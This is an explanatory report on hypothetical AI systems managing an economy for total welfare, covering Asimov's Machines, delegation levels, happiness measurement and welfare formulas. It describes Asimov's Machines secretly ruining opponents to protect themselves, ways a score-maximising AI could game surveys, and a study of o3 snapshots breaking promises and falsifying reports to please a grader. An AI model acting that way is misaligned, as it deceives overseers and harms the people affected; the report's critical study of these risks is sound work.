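# AI Managers That Maximise Welfare: Who Decides Which Industries and People Lose

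## An AI that manages the economy for everyone's happiness

An AI manager is an AI system that allocates resources across all or a large part of an economy to pursue a set objective. The objective could be output, growth, or the total happiness of everyone who lives in the economy. An AI manager that pursued total happiness would decide how much steel a country makes, where it builds its ports and, eventually, what it stops making. Mines, mills and fisheries support whole towns, so these decisions help or harm sectors, meaning industries together with the people and places that depend on them. An AI manager decides who will be worse off when it shrinks a sector because people elsewhere gain more than the sector's own people lose.

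An AI that manages a whole economy is still hypothetical. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have worked on parts of the problem, and a science fiction writer described much of it in 1950.

### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov (1950) described four AI managers in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. In the story, set in 2052, a world federation has divided the Earth into four regions, and a giant computer called the Machine directs production in each one. The Machines obey Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Unemployment, famine and war have ended. Who owns a factory hardly matters any more, because every sensible owner does what the Machine recommends.

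Humans still hold the high offices. Stephen Byerley is World Co-ordinator, with a Vice-Co-ordinator under him in each region. This report uses "coordinator" more broadly, for any human official whose job is to direct, check or overrule an AI manager.

Byerley has noticed small things going wrong. World Steel has made 20,000 long tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have fallen short since spring, and a plant at Tientsin that grows yeast for food has laid men off. None of this does much damage, but it worries Byerley because the Machines should make no errors at all, and he has no way to find out whether they have made any. The research director of the firm that builds them tells him that no human could check, because mathematicians designed one artificial brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and went on like that for ten steps.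 When Byerley has the steel figures fed back to a Machine with a request to explain the surplus, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

Byerley tours the regions and repeatedly finds that the man in charge of a failing venture belongs to the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines. Rama Vrasayana ran an iodine plant until a more efficient rival opened in the same city and bankrupted him. The Machine had allowed the rival to open and, oddly, had never warned Vrasayana to modernise or merge. Francisco Villafranca, the canal's engineer, was offered a lower post after a cave-in but quit, protesting that the Machine had originally given him different figures. Byerley concludes that the Society's members are deliberately disobeying the Machines to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society and demand an oath from anyone who takes an executive or technical post.

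Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist he has called in, argues that disobedience cannot explain the errors, because the Machine treats an executive's record of ignoring instructions as data. If a mill manager always makes a tenth less than he should, a Machine that needs 900 tons will order 1,000. So the bad results must be intentional. The Machines work for humanity as a whole, so for them the First Law becomes a rule against harming humanity. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and the most likely cause of future disruption is the destruction of the Machines. They therefore protect themselves first, by gradually removing their enemies from positions of influence and hurting each one no more than necessary. They keep this secret because knowing it would make people unhappy.

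Calvin admits that this is a guess. Only a Machine could confirm it, and the Machine declines to explain. Her claim that the harm is minimal also deserves more doubt than Byerley gives it. If she is right about Villafranca, a Machine caused a cave-in on a building site to remove one engineer, and the evidence that nobody died is a regional official's offhand recollection. She also leaves out the few thousand workers laid off at Tientsin.

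### Whether humanity ever had a say

Byerley protests that, if Calvin is right, mankind has "lost its own say in its future". "It never had any, really," Calvin answers. She says people were always at the mercy of the climate, war and economic forces they did not understand, and that the Machines now understand those forces. People might be happiest in a farming society with a smaller population, in one great city, or under a caste system. According to Calvin, only the Machines can know which, and they will take humanity there, preferably without telling it. When Byerley calls this horrible, she replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!" A retelling in Deseret News (2026) omits Asimov's "perhaps" and has Calvin simply call the Machines' rule wonderful.

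Her reply is somewhat persuasive. A weaver who lost his job in the slump of the 1930s had no say in the slump, and being told that humanity was in charge of its own future would have been little comfort to him. Byerley is not a consistent defender of the popular voice either. Minutes earlier he was ready to ban a political movement, and he conceded that the ban would take away some civil liberties.

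But Calvin treats having little control as the same as having none. People hurt by the old economic forces could form unions, vote governments out and change the law without the business cycle singling them out for it. By her own account, the Machines identify the people who organise against them and take away their jobs. She says no one can stop them, because they will deal with any challenger as they are dealing with the Society. People therefore have less say than they had before. Whether people should ever hand such power to AI is still disputed, and *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports a clash over it among heads of AI companies.

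### Trust, right and control

Byerley complains that people no longer decide, and Calvin answers, in effect, that the Machines decide better. Both can be right, because they are arguing about different things. It helps to separate three questions that the story combines.

The question of trust is whether the AI manager would choose the losers well, knowing enough about the economy and giving each person's loss its proper weight. The question of authority is who is entitled to make a choice that other people must live with. The question of control is whether the coordinators can still find out what the system is doing and make it do something else. A favourable answer to one question does not guarantee a favourable answer to another, as four cases show.

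| Case | Does the AI manager choose well? | Does it have the right to choose? | Can coordinators change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Machines, if Calvin is right | Yes | No | No |
| A parliament votes, after open debate, to let an AI manager run the steel sector for two years; its forecasts are poor and it closes the wrong mills | No | Yes | Yes |
| A junta installs an excellent AI manager and keeps a hand on the switch | Yes | No | Yes |
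| Voters lawfully adopt an AI manager that works well; thirty years on, no official knows how to run the economy without it | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. People willingly followed the Machines' economic direction, and a defender could say this gave the Machines the right to decide, but nobody agreed to a secret campaign against a political movement. In the last case, a critic could say that the right to decide lapses once nobody can take it back. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how the right depends on control, which makes sense only if the two are distinct.

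Trust, the right to decide, and control are separate questions, so evidence about one may not settle the others. An AI manager's record of good forecasts helps show whether people should trust it, but not whether it has the right to decide which industries close. An election can give that right even if the closures that follow are unwise. An off-switch gives people control only if they can tell when to use it.

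### Four degrees of delegation

How much control the coordinators keep depends first on how much they delegate to the AI. Engineers have long graded how much control people give to machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank created for operating undersea machines remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later refined the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Four levels are enough for an economy. The example here is a country with a dozen steel mills, one of them old and expensive to run.

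At the lowest degree, the AI only calculates. A coordinator chooses the question, such as what would happen to steel prices, power demand and local employment if an old mill closed. The AI returns figures, and the coordinator draws the conclusion.

An AI that advises goes further by comparing all twelve mills, ranking the options and recommending that the old one close next spring. Nothing happens unless the coordinator acts, but the system has shaped the choice, and people may never consider an option it left off the list.

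Next, the AI decides subject to veto. It issues a closure order that takes effect in thirty days unless a coordinator blocks it.

At the highest degree, the AI decides alone. It redirects the old mill's ore, credit and electricity to the other eleven, so the old mill shuts, and the coordinator learns of this afterwards.

The scale draws heavily on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sorts AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) by the role left to the user. From the lowest level of autonomy to the highest, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer with activity logs and an emergency off-switch. The approver resembles a coordinator with a veto, except that an action needing approval does not happen if the user fails to respond, while an action subject to veto goes ahead. Under a veto rule, a coordinator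 who receives 400 closure orders and has time to read only 40 lets 360 sectors shrink by default.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a very able system can still be required to consult its user before every step. If they are right, a government can choose not to move up the scale, however capable AI becomes. But they warn against reading too much into the labels, because an agent that needs only a simple click of approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

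Asimov's four Vice-Co-ordinators show how far people's descriptions of an AI's role can be from the facts. All four hold the same kind of office and work with the same kind of Machine. Mackenzie, in the North, calls it only a tool, one that cannot even replace the buyers who grade cotton by feel, because they cannot explain what they are feeling for. Szegeczowska, in Europe, describes it as a source of advice about what would be best. Ngoma, in the Tropics, follows its instructions but is confident that his people could manage without it. Ching, in the East, cheerfully says that his post leaves him little to do: "The Machine does all the work." If Calvin is right that the Machines allow for disobedience in advance, only Ching understands his job, because a refusal from any of the other three would change nothing.

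In late 2026, people trust AI agents with errands and some skilled work. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The company's research agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Governments are starting to delegate too. The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its government sectors and services to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). The first phase covers public services and leaves people to decide which industries shrink.

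### How a welfare objective differs from a market or a profit motive

Mills close without any AI manager, and Deseret News notes that companies already use AI to run supply chains, price groceries and raise rents. An AI manager would change the reason for closing a mill.

Suppose the old mill shuts because its customers have found cheaper steel abroad and its bank has stopped lending. Thousands of people in the market made decisions about their own money, and none of them decided that the town should lose. The market has no overall objective, and what people want affects it only in proportion to what they can pay.

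Now suppose that one company owns all twelve mills and runs software that maximises its profit. This software has an objective, and the owners can change it or switch the software off, at least as long as automated companies remain under their owners' oversight. The town's misery affects the software's decisions only when it costs the company money, for example in severance pay or a fine.

An AI manager that aims at welfare counts the steelworkers' loss as a loss in its own right. This will sometimes save their jobs, because the manager has a reason to keep a loss-making mill open when closing it would hurt the town more than it helped everyone else. When the manager does close a mill, it has judged that other people's gains outweigh the workers' losses. A steelworker ruined by the market can blame bad luck or foreign competition, but one ruined by an AI manager has lost out because of a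 judgement about how much his loss matters, and he has grounds to ask who made that judgement and how.

The owner of a failed business may not know that there is anyone to ask. Vrasayana's iodine plant failed because a better plant opened nearby, and the official who told Byerley about it blamed competition. If an AI manager works through prices, credit and decisions about where to build rival plants, its effects would look much like those of a market.

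An AI manager would also need a measure of what it is maximising. Company software can use profit, which is already recorded in the accounts, in a single currency and under rules that accountants settled long ago. No accounts record a nation's happiness, so whoever builds an AI manager has to define happiness and decide how to measure it before the system can compare one town's share with another's.

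## What happiness means and how it is measured

Suppose an AI manager closes a mine but pays the miners their full wages until they reach pension age. Whether it has harmed them depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. As the Happier Lives Institute notes in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), wealth is only a means to something else, so the miners' pay is not enough to tell us whether they were harmed.

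### Three accounts of a miner on full pay

The British philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families in 1984. His division has become standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more detailed classification.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. After a mine closes, a miner who sleeps late, goes fishing and no longer coughs is better off, while one who is bored and ashamed is worse off. The mine itself doesn't matter on this view, so anything that felt equally pleasant would make up for losing it.

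According to desire theories, well-being is getting what one wants. A miner who only ever wanted the wage has lost nothing, but the closure frustrates the desires of a miner who wanted to work beside his brother and see the village survive. This is true even if he feels cheerful, because a desire is fulfilled only when the thing desired happens.

Objective list theories count certain things as good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These commonly include friendship, knowledge, health and achievement. The miner has lost a skilled trade and perhaps the company of his crew, and his pay replaces neither, though his healthier lungs are a gain. But someone has to choose what goes on the list, and the miner may disagree with the choices.

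Accounts of welfare can disagree about whether a change was good for someone. A miner might be happier day to day since his mine closed but still wish it were open. A hedonist would say that the AI manager did him a favour by closing it, and a desire theorist could say that it wronged him, so choosing a measure of welfare means choosing between these verdicts.

### What an AI manager could count

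Income is the easiest thing to count because employers and tax offices already record it. The miner on full pay has lost no income, so a manager that tracked only income could not detect the harm.

Since 2011, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, has directly asked large samples of adults, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The average was 7.51 in 2025, down from 7.66 before the pandemic, according to the World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report 2026*. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant (2020) argues that anyone who treats life satisfaction as well-being holds a kind of desire theory, one concerned with what a person wants from life as a whole. If he is right, a government that adopts this question takes a position in the philosophical dispute about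 what well-being is.

A hedonist would prefer moment-by-moment reports of how people feel. Researchers collect these by prompting people at random times of day, usually by phone. The nearest official equivalent is a question from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) about how happy people felt yesterday. The ONS also asks how satisfied people are with their lives as a whole, but the results differ. In late 2025, 8.1% of adults reported low happiness and 4.9% reported low life satisfaction.

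For an objective list, a manager could use indicators such as crime rates, health and access to nature. The ONS publishes many of these, but someone has to decide how much each one matters before they can be combined into one number.

The UK Treasury has gone furthest in turning survey answers into a unit planners can use. The unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. This is still the official figure, and the *Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for judging public spending, refers officials to the wellbeing guidance for the latest value. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update that guidance, the Chancellor cited the 2021 text and announced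 no new one (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). Officials adjust the figure for inflation and economic growth, and *How do you measure a child's wellbeing?* (Bahl, 2025) gives it as £15,920 in 2024 prices.

The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. The first starts from the value the government already puts on a year of life in full health, £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems score about 8 for life satisfaction, and the Treasury assumes that a life no better than death would score 1. A healthy year is worth the difference of seven points, so one point is worth a seventh of £70,158, or £10,023. The second estimate starts from a study of how life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so a 10% pay rise adds about as much satisfaction for a cleaner as for a surgeon. Dividing average earnings of £30,673 by the strength of that relationship, 1.96,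 gives £15,649.

These figures rest partly on thin evidence. A small survey that the Treasury cites put the score for a life no better than death at about 2, and using 2 instead of 1 would raise the lower estimate to about £11,700. The Treasury is open about such assumptions. An AI manager that used the WELLBY would apply them to every industry in the country.

### What a job is worth beyond its pay

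HM Treasury uses an estimate that unemployment lowers life satisfaction in the UK by 0.46 points (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.53). The estimate excludes the effects of lost income and poorer health. This drop is about three times the fall in the national average since before the pandemic. At £13,000 a point, it comes to £5,980 a year for each unemployed person.

A cash payment of £5,980, the standard price of the loss, would not fully make up for it, though, because extra money adds less satisfaction as income rises. Under the Treasury's formula for this effect, a miner on average earnings would need about £8,100 a year on top of his full pay to be as satisfied as before.

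People adapt to many misfortunes, but the Treasury summarises the evidence on unemployment as "No adaptation", meaning that life satisfaction stays lower for as long as a person is out of work. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2023) combined 46 samples from 29 studies that followed people over time, and found that the damage grows with the length of unemployment and is greater for men. Unhappy people might be more likely to lose their jobs, which would exaggerate the effect, but studies of factory closures, in which contented workers lose their jobs too, also find a large effect.

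Hardly anyone in these studies lost a job and kept the full wage, so statisticians estimate that case by comparing people with similar incomes, and they can get it wrong. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, came closer to testing it directly. They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to three groups. One did paid survey work for about three days a week over two months. Another received the same money but only had to answer a weekly questionnaire, and a control group received only a small fee for answering it.

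Work raised an index of mental well-being by 0.21 units, while the money alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance. After eight weeks, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. The clearest explanation in the data was that a job made people feel more valuable to their families.

That is good evidence that pay and work are separate goods, but weaker evidence about miners. The refugees gained a part-time job after long idleness, in a camp where most people had symptoms of depression, and Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to other settings. A 58-year-old miner who stopped work on full pay might call himself retired, and few people would look down on him for that.

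Even if the loss of 0.46 points is right, the gains that would offset it are hard to observe. If 10,000 miners lose 0.46 points each, a gain of 0.0046 points for each of a million other people would balance the total. No ordinary survey could detect a gain that small. Answers typically differ from the average by around two points, so even a sample of 100,000 people would leave a margin of error larger than the gain. Only the miners' loss would be large enough to show up in surveys, so the AI manager would have to calculate the gain from a model of the economy.

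### Whether the scores are only rankings

All these sums treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang criticised that assumption in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). A survey answer shows that a person who says 7 is doing better than he would be at 6, but not how much better.

If everyone in one town answers 6 on a happiness survey, while in a second town half the people answer 4 and half answer 9, the second town has the higher average, 6.5. But the gap in happiness between 4 and 6 may be wider than the gap between 6 and 9. If answers of 4, 6 and 9 stand for true levels of 2, 6 and 8, the second town's true average is 5, and the first town is happier. Both versions of the scale keep the answers in the same order, and the survey data can't be used to tell which is right. Bond and Lang reversed the standard result in each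 of nine well-known areas of happiness research by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in 2020 that most such reversals are either impossible or require people to use the scale in very lopsided ways. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used data on about 700,000 people in three countries to compare their scores with their later behaviour. People who gave low scores to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave them later, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Such a regular pattern would be surprising if the steps on the scale were very unequal.

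These replies support the finding that unemployment hurts more than they support the exact figure of 0.46. A miner whose answer drops from 7 to 5 is worse off however the steps on the scale are spaced, provided he still uses the scale in the same way. But an AI manager has to weigh his two-point loss against other people's gains of a fraction of a point, and the spacing can then determine whether the mine closes.

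### Why a good measure fails as a target

A life satisfaction score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for happiness. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, usually summarised as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A survey score reflects both how well people's lives are going and everything else that affects their answers, such as the weather, the order of the questions or a wish to please the interviewer. As long as nobody tries to change those other influences, a rising average is a fairly good sign that lives are improving.

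An AI manager compares thousands of policies and picks the one with the highest predicted score. That policy will probably make people better off and also raise survey scores by more than the real improvement. In the simplest statistical model, where the real improvement and the survey error vary independently and by the same amount, a policy with a predicted gain of one point produces only half a point of real improvement on average.

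Measuring happiness by survey becomes much less reliable if an AI manager can cheaply change people's answers without making them happier. Suppose a mental health programme raises life satisfaction by one point at a cost of £5,000 a person, while a letter sent before the survey raises people's answers by one point for £5. A manager that maximises the score will send letters until they stop working. A civil servant choosing between a clinic and a bypass would never face this temptation, because the letter was not one of her options. A more capable system considers more options and is more likely to find the letter.

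So an AI manager could raise the average after a mine closure in at least four ways:

- **Improve lives.** It could find the miners work they value, or treat their depression.
- **Change how people answer.** It could time the survey for the week after a public holiday, or let it be known that towns with low scores attract inspectors.
- **Lower what people hope for.** It could use schools and local media to teach the miners' children to expect little, so that they grow up content with little.
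- **Change who answers.** If ten people in a hundred score 5 and the rest score 7.5, the average is 7.25. When the ten move abroad, it rises to 7.5, and nobody who stayed is better off.

Lowering people's hopes is the hardest of these to rule out. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, and the philosopher Jon Elster compared it to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The miners' children would truthfully tell the survey that they were satisfied. If they also felt good, a hedonist would have to count this as a real gain. Many desire theorists would look for a way to discount wishes that someone had deliberately lowered, and an objective list theorist would point to the education the children never had. The finding that people do not adapt to unemployment also means that the miners' low scores will not recover by themselves. The manager would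 therefore have a lasting reason to find them jobs or lower their expectations, whichever was cheaper.

The life satisfaction question does not suit children under ten, and Bahl notes that the WELLBY therefore leaves out about 11% of the UK population. An AI manager that maximises WELLBYs could shift harm onto these children without lowering its score.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing optimisation with satisficing, which means stopping once a result is good enough. This would help, because a manager that stops at an average of 7.5 has less reason to search for strange policies than one that always tries to raise the average. But the letters would also bring the average to 7.5, and they would cost less than the clinics.

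### Evidence that AI models learn to please the grader

Goodhart's law applies to an AI manager told to maximise a score. Its builders might instead tell it to improve people's lives and use the survey only to check how well it is doing. A July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough.

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two look identical whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

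The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, textbooks and company memos. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the researchers reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy favoured the style its documents linked to the grader, the model was following the grader. The researchers chose trivial differences in style, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither style was better. They always gave the grader and another party opposite preferences because, in early trials, models given one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

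The team tested four snapshots of o3, an older OpenAI model, from one training run that included no safety training. Later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The model's choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

They also tested honesty with a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. When the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time. When they stated that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the job finished, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second task, which pressured the model to falsify figures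 in reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

The fuller paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes checks on the method. One check used a model that Redwood Research, a separate safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the same model without that training. The shift rose much less in a second cheating model, from 2 points to 15. The method was also less reliable for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

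The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. The tested o3 snapshots had none of the safety training that companies give models before release. None of the models ran anything like an economy or had a survey to manipulate, so the results do not show whether, or how often, an AI manager would cheat.

If developers trained an AI manager by rewarding it for higher life satisfaction scores in a survey, it might learn to raise the scores rather than improve people's lives, even though every instruction it received was about people's lives. Years of rising scores would not reveal which it had learned, since both kinds of manager would produce them. To find out, its overseers would need cases where raising scores and improving lives call for different actions, such as a closed mine whose former workers have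 stopped answering the survey. A manager that had learned to improve lives would have a reason to find out how the miners were, while one that had learned to raise scores would have a reason to leave them off the survey list.

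## How adding people up decides which industry loses

Closing a mine would raise some people's welfare and lower others'. Even with an accurate score for how well each person's life is going, an AI manager could not decide whether to close the mine without a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's welfare levels into one number. The manager picks the option that makes this number, called aggregate welfare, largest.

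In a hypothetical country, everyone scores 7 on the 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale, and a subsidy keeps open a mine that employs 10,000 people. If the mine closes, its workers fall from 7 to 4, and the government spends the subsidy on clinics and buses that raise a million other people from 7 to 7.04. The workers' fall is severe, at more than six times the 0.46 points that HM Treasury attributes to unemployment itself, so they would have lost income, health and neighbours as well as their jobs.

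### What each formula does with the mine

The simplest social welfare function is the plain sum, which classical utilitarians use:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Here W is aggregate welfare, u₁ is the first person's welfare, and n is the number of people. The million gain 0.04 points each, or 40,000 points a year in total. The miners lose 3 points each, or 30,000 in total. Aggregate welfare rises by 10,000 points, so a manager using the plain sum closes the mine. At the Treasury's price of £13,000 a point, the closure is worth £130 million a year.

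A weighted sum multiplies each person's welfare by a welfare weight, which sets how much that person's gains and losses count relative to other people's:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If everyone else has a weight of 1, any weight above 4/3 on the miners raises their weighted loss above 40,000 and keeps the mine open.

Other formulas give extra weight to people because they are badly off, whoever they are. A common family is

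W = the sum of u^(1−e) / (1−e) over everyone, or the sum of ln u when e = 1

The number e sets how much extra weight the formula gives to the badly off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. At e = 0 there is no extra weight, and the formula is a plain sum. At e = 1, a small gain to someone at 4 counts 1.75 times as much as the same gain to someone at 7, and at e = 2 it counts about three times as much. With e = 1, the million's gain is 5,698 units and the miners' loss is 5,596, so the formula supports closure. With e = 2, the gain is 812 and the loss is 1,071, so it doesn't. The result changes when e rises above about 1.06.

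The most protective formula counts only the person who is worst off:

W = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

Economists call this maximin and associate it with the philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out that he applied his principle to primary goods, such as income and opportunities, and not to welfare. Closing the mine would lower the lowest score in the country from 7 to 4, so under maximin the mine stays open. It would stay open even if closing it raised the other million people to 10.

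| Formula | Change in aggregate welfare if the mine closes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +10,000 | Close |
| Weighted sum, miners at 1.5 | −5,000 | Keep open |
| e = 1 | about +102 | Close |
| e = 2 | about −260 | Keep open |
| Worst off only | −3 | Keep open |

The units differ from row to row, so only the signs are comparable.

Maximin protects the miners only because nobody else in this country is doing badly. Suppose one woman elsewhere scored 3, and closing the mine would bring her to 3.1. A manager using maximin would then put 10,000 people out of work to raise her score by 0.1. If she stayed at 3 either way, the two options would tie. Leximin, a variant explained in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004), breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, so it would again keep the mine open.

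### How small errors change the verdict

The plain sum favours closure if each of the million people gains 0.04 points. If each gains less than 0.03, their total gain is under 30,000 and the mine should stay open. Ordinary surveys are too imprecise to tell 0.04 from 0.03, so the manager would rely on a forecast. An error of 0.01 in the forecast gain per person changes the total by 10,000 points, while the same error about the miners changes it by 100. The result is therefore most sensitive to the average gain among the million, which is also the hardest quantity to measure.

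Formulas that favour the badly off have a different weakness, because their results depend on where the scale starts. If the manager counts welfare from 1, the Treasury's score for a life no better than death, everyone starts at 6 instead of 7, and closure lowers the miners to 3 and raises the others to 6.04. With e = 1, closure now loses by about 287 units where it had won by 102, although no one's life has changed. The plain sum gives the same answer wherever the scale starts. Blackorby and Bossert show that the power formulas need a scale with a true zero, as weight has, and no one has established where the zero of life satisfaction lies.

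With e = 1, a single person with a score of 0 makes aggregate welfare minus infinity, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. No gain to anyone else can then make up for pushing someone to 0. Blackorby and Bossert's version of the family avoids this by allowing only values of e below 1. For this mine, closure gives higher aggregate welfare at all of those values.

### Harsanyi's argument for the plain sum

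Because the formulas disagree so much, an argument that singled one out would be valuable. The economist John Harsanyi published such an argument in 1955, starting from gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call his argument a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory.

Harsanyi assumed that expected utility theory holds both for what is good for each person and for what is good overall. Under this theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. He also assumed a principle called ex ante Pareto. Under this principle, if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

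Adding people up follows from these premises, although none of them involves addition. Suppose Ann, a miner, wants to keep her job and Bob, a commuter, wants a faster train. Under one policy, a coin toss decides whether both get what they want or neither does. Under another, the coin decides which one of them does. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of getting what they want under either policy. The policies are therefore equally good by ex ante Pareto, so the average value of "both" and "neither" equals the average value of "Ann only" and "Bob only". If "neither" is worth zero, "both" must be worth "Ann only" plus "Bob only".

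The proof shows that the value of Ann's job and the value of Bob's train add together, but it doesn't fix how large either value is, so the welfare weights remain open. Equal weights require a principle of impartiality, under which it makes no difference who has which level of welfare. A sum of welfare also requires Bernoulli's hypothesis, which holds that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it gives that person more welfare on average.

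Critics have attacked every step.

People's choices often violate expected utility theory, as the French economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953. This is only limited evidence against the premise, because the premise is about what is good for people, and they may choose badly.

The assumption that expected utility theory also holds for society is easier to challenge. If one of two identical mines must close, then under the theory closing either one is as good as tossing a coin to decide. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both sides a fair chance. A defender can reply that being treated fairly is part of a person's welfare, but then the AI manager has to measure fairness too.

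Ex ante Pareto is harder to accept when some people are certain to lose. Imagine that the government drew the 10,000 losers by lot from all 1,010,000 people. Everyone would face a 1 in 101 chance of losing 3 points and would otherwise gain 0.04, an average gain of about 0.01. If average gains are what matter, the lottery is good for everybody, so under ex ante Pareto it should go ahead. Yet the manager knows before the draw that 10,000 people will end up at 4. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, cites Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve among the opponents of this premise. They argue that society should decide as it would with full information, in which case 10,000 people would have a strong reason to object.

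Ex ante Pareto is also questionable when people disagree about the probabilities. Suppose a battery plant will replace the mine. The miners support the plan because they are sure that battery prices will rise and the plant will hire them. Taxpayers support it because they are sure that batteries will get cheaper. Everyone is in favour, but only because each group believes something the other rejects. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's results hold when the probabilities are known and do not extend to this kind of uncertainty. Nearly every decision to close an industry involves such uncertainty.

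The most discussed objection concerns Bernoulli's hypothesis. Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that the numbers Harsanyi added up describe people's attitudes to gambles and may not measure their welfare. Suppose each person's number is the square root of their welfare. Two people with welfare of 5 each then have a higher total than one with 10 and one with 0, even though total welfare is the same, so Harsanyi's own premises can lead to prioritarianism.

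Bernoulli's hypothesis also implies that a moderately good life for certain is no better than an even chance of twice as much welfare or none. Many people would refuse that bet. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence, though it is a weak basis for a decision such as closing a mine. Harsanyi's other premises already imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out as the symmetrical one.

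Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that words like "well-being" never had a precise scale, so he was free to define one using gambles, and that the dispute with Sen and Weymark is mostly about words. This may rescue Harsanyi, but it would not help an AI manager that adds up survey scores, because his argument supports adding them only if they match the numbers that the gambles would give.

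The argument does show that risk and inequality are closely connected. Harsanyi asked what an observer would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone. In the mine example, she faces the same odds as in the lottery. She closes the mine if she cares only about the average, but keeps it open if her caution matches e = 2 in the formula. Rawls put people behind a similar veil of ignorance and concluded that they would protect the worst off.

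### Whether one person's points equal another's

Impartiality makes sense only if there is a fact about whether Ann is better off than Bob. In an influential 1932 argument, the British economist Lionel Robbins denied that such comparisons could be meaningful, because nobody has direct access to another person's mind. If he was right, the miners' 30,000 points can't be meaningfully compared with the others' 40,000.

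Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that people make these comparisons constantly, as when someone gives a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He proposed that the same laws determine how everyone's welfare depends on their circumstances and on psychological traits such as taste and upbringing. We know those laws poorly, so our comparisons will often be wrong, especially across cultures and social classes, but they are still meaningful because they can be right or wrong.

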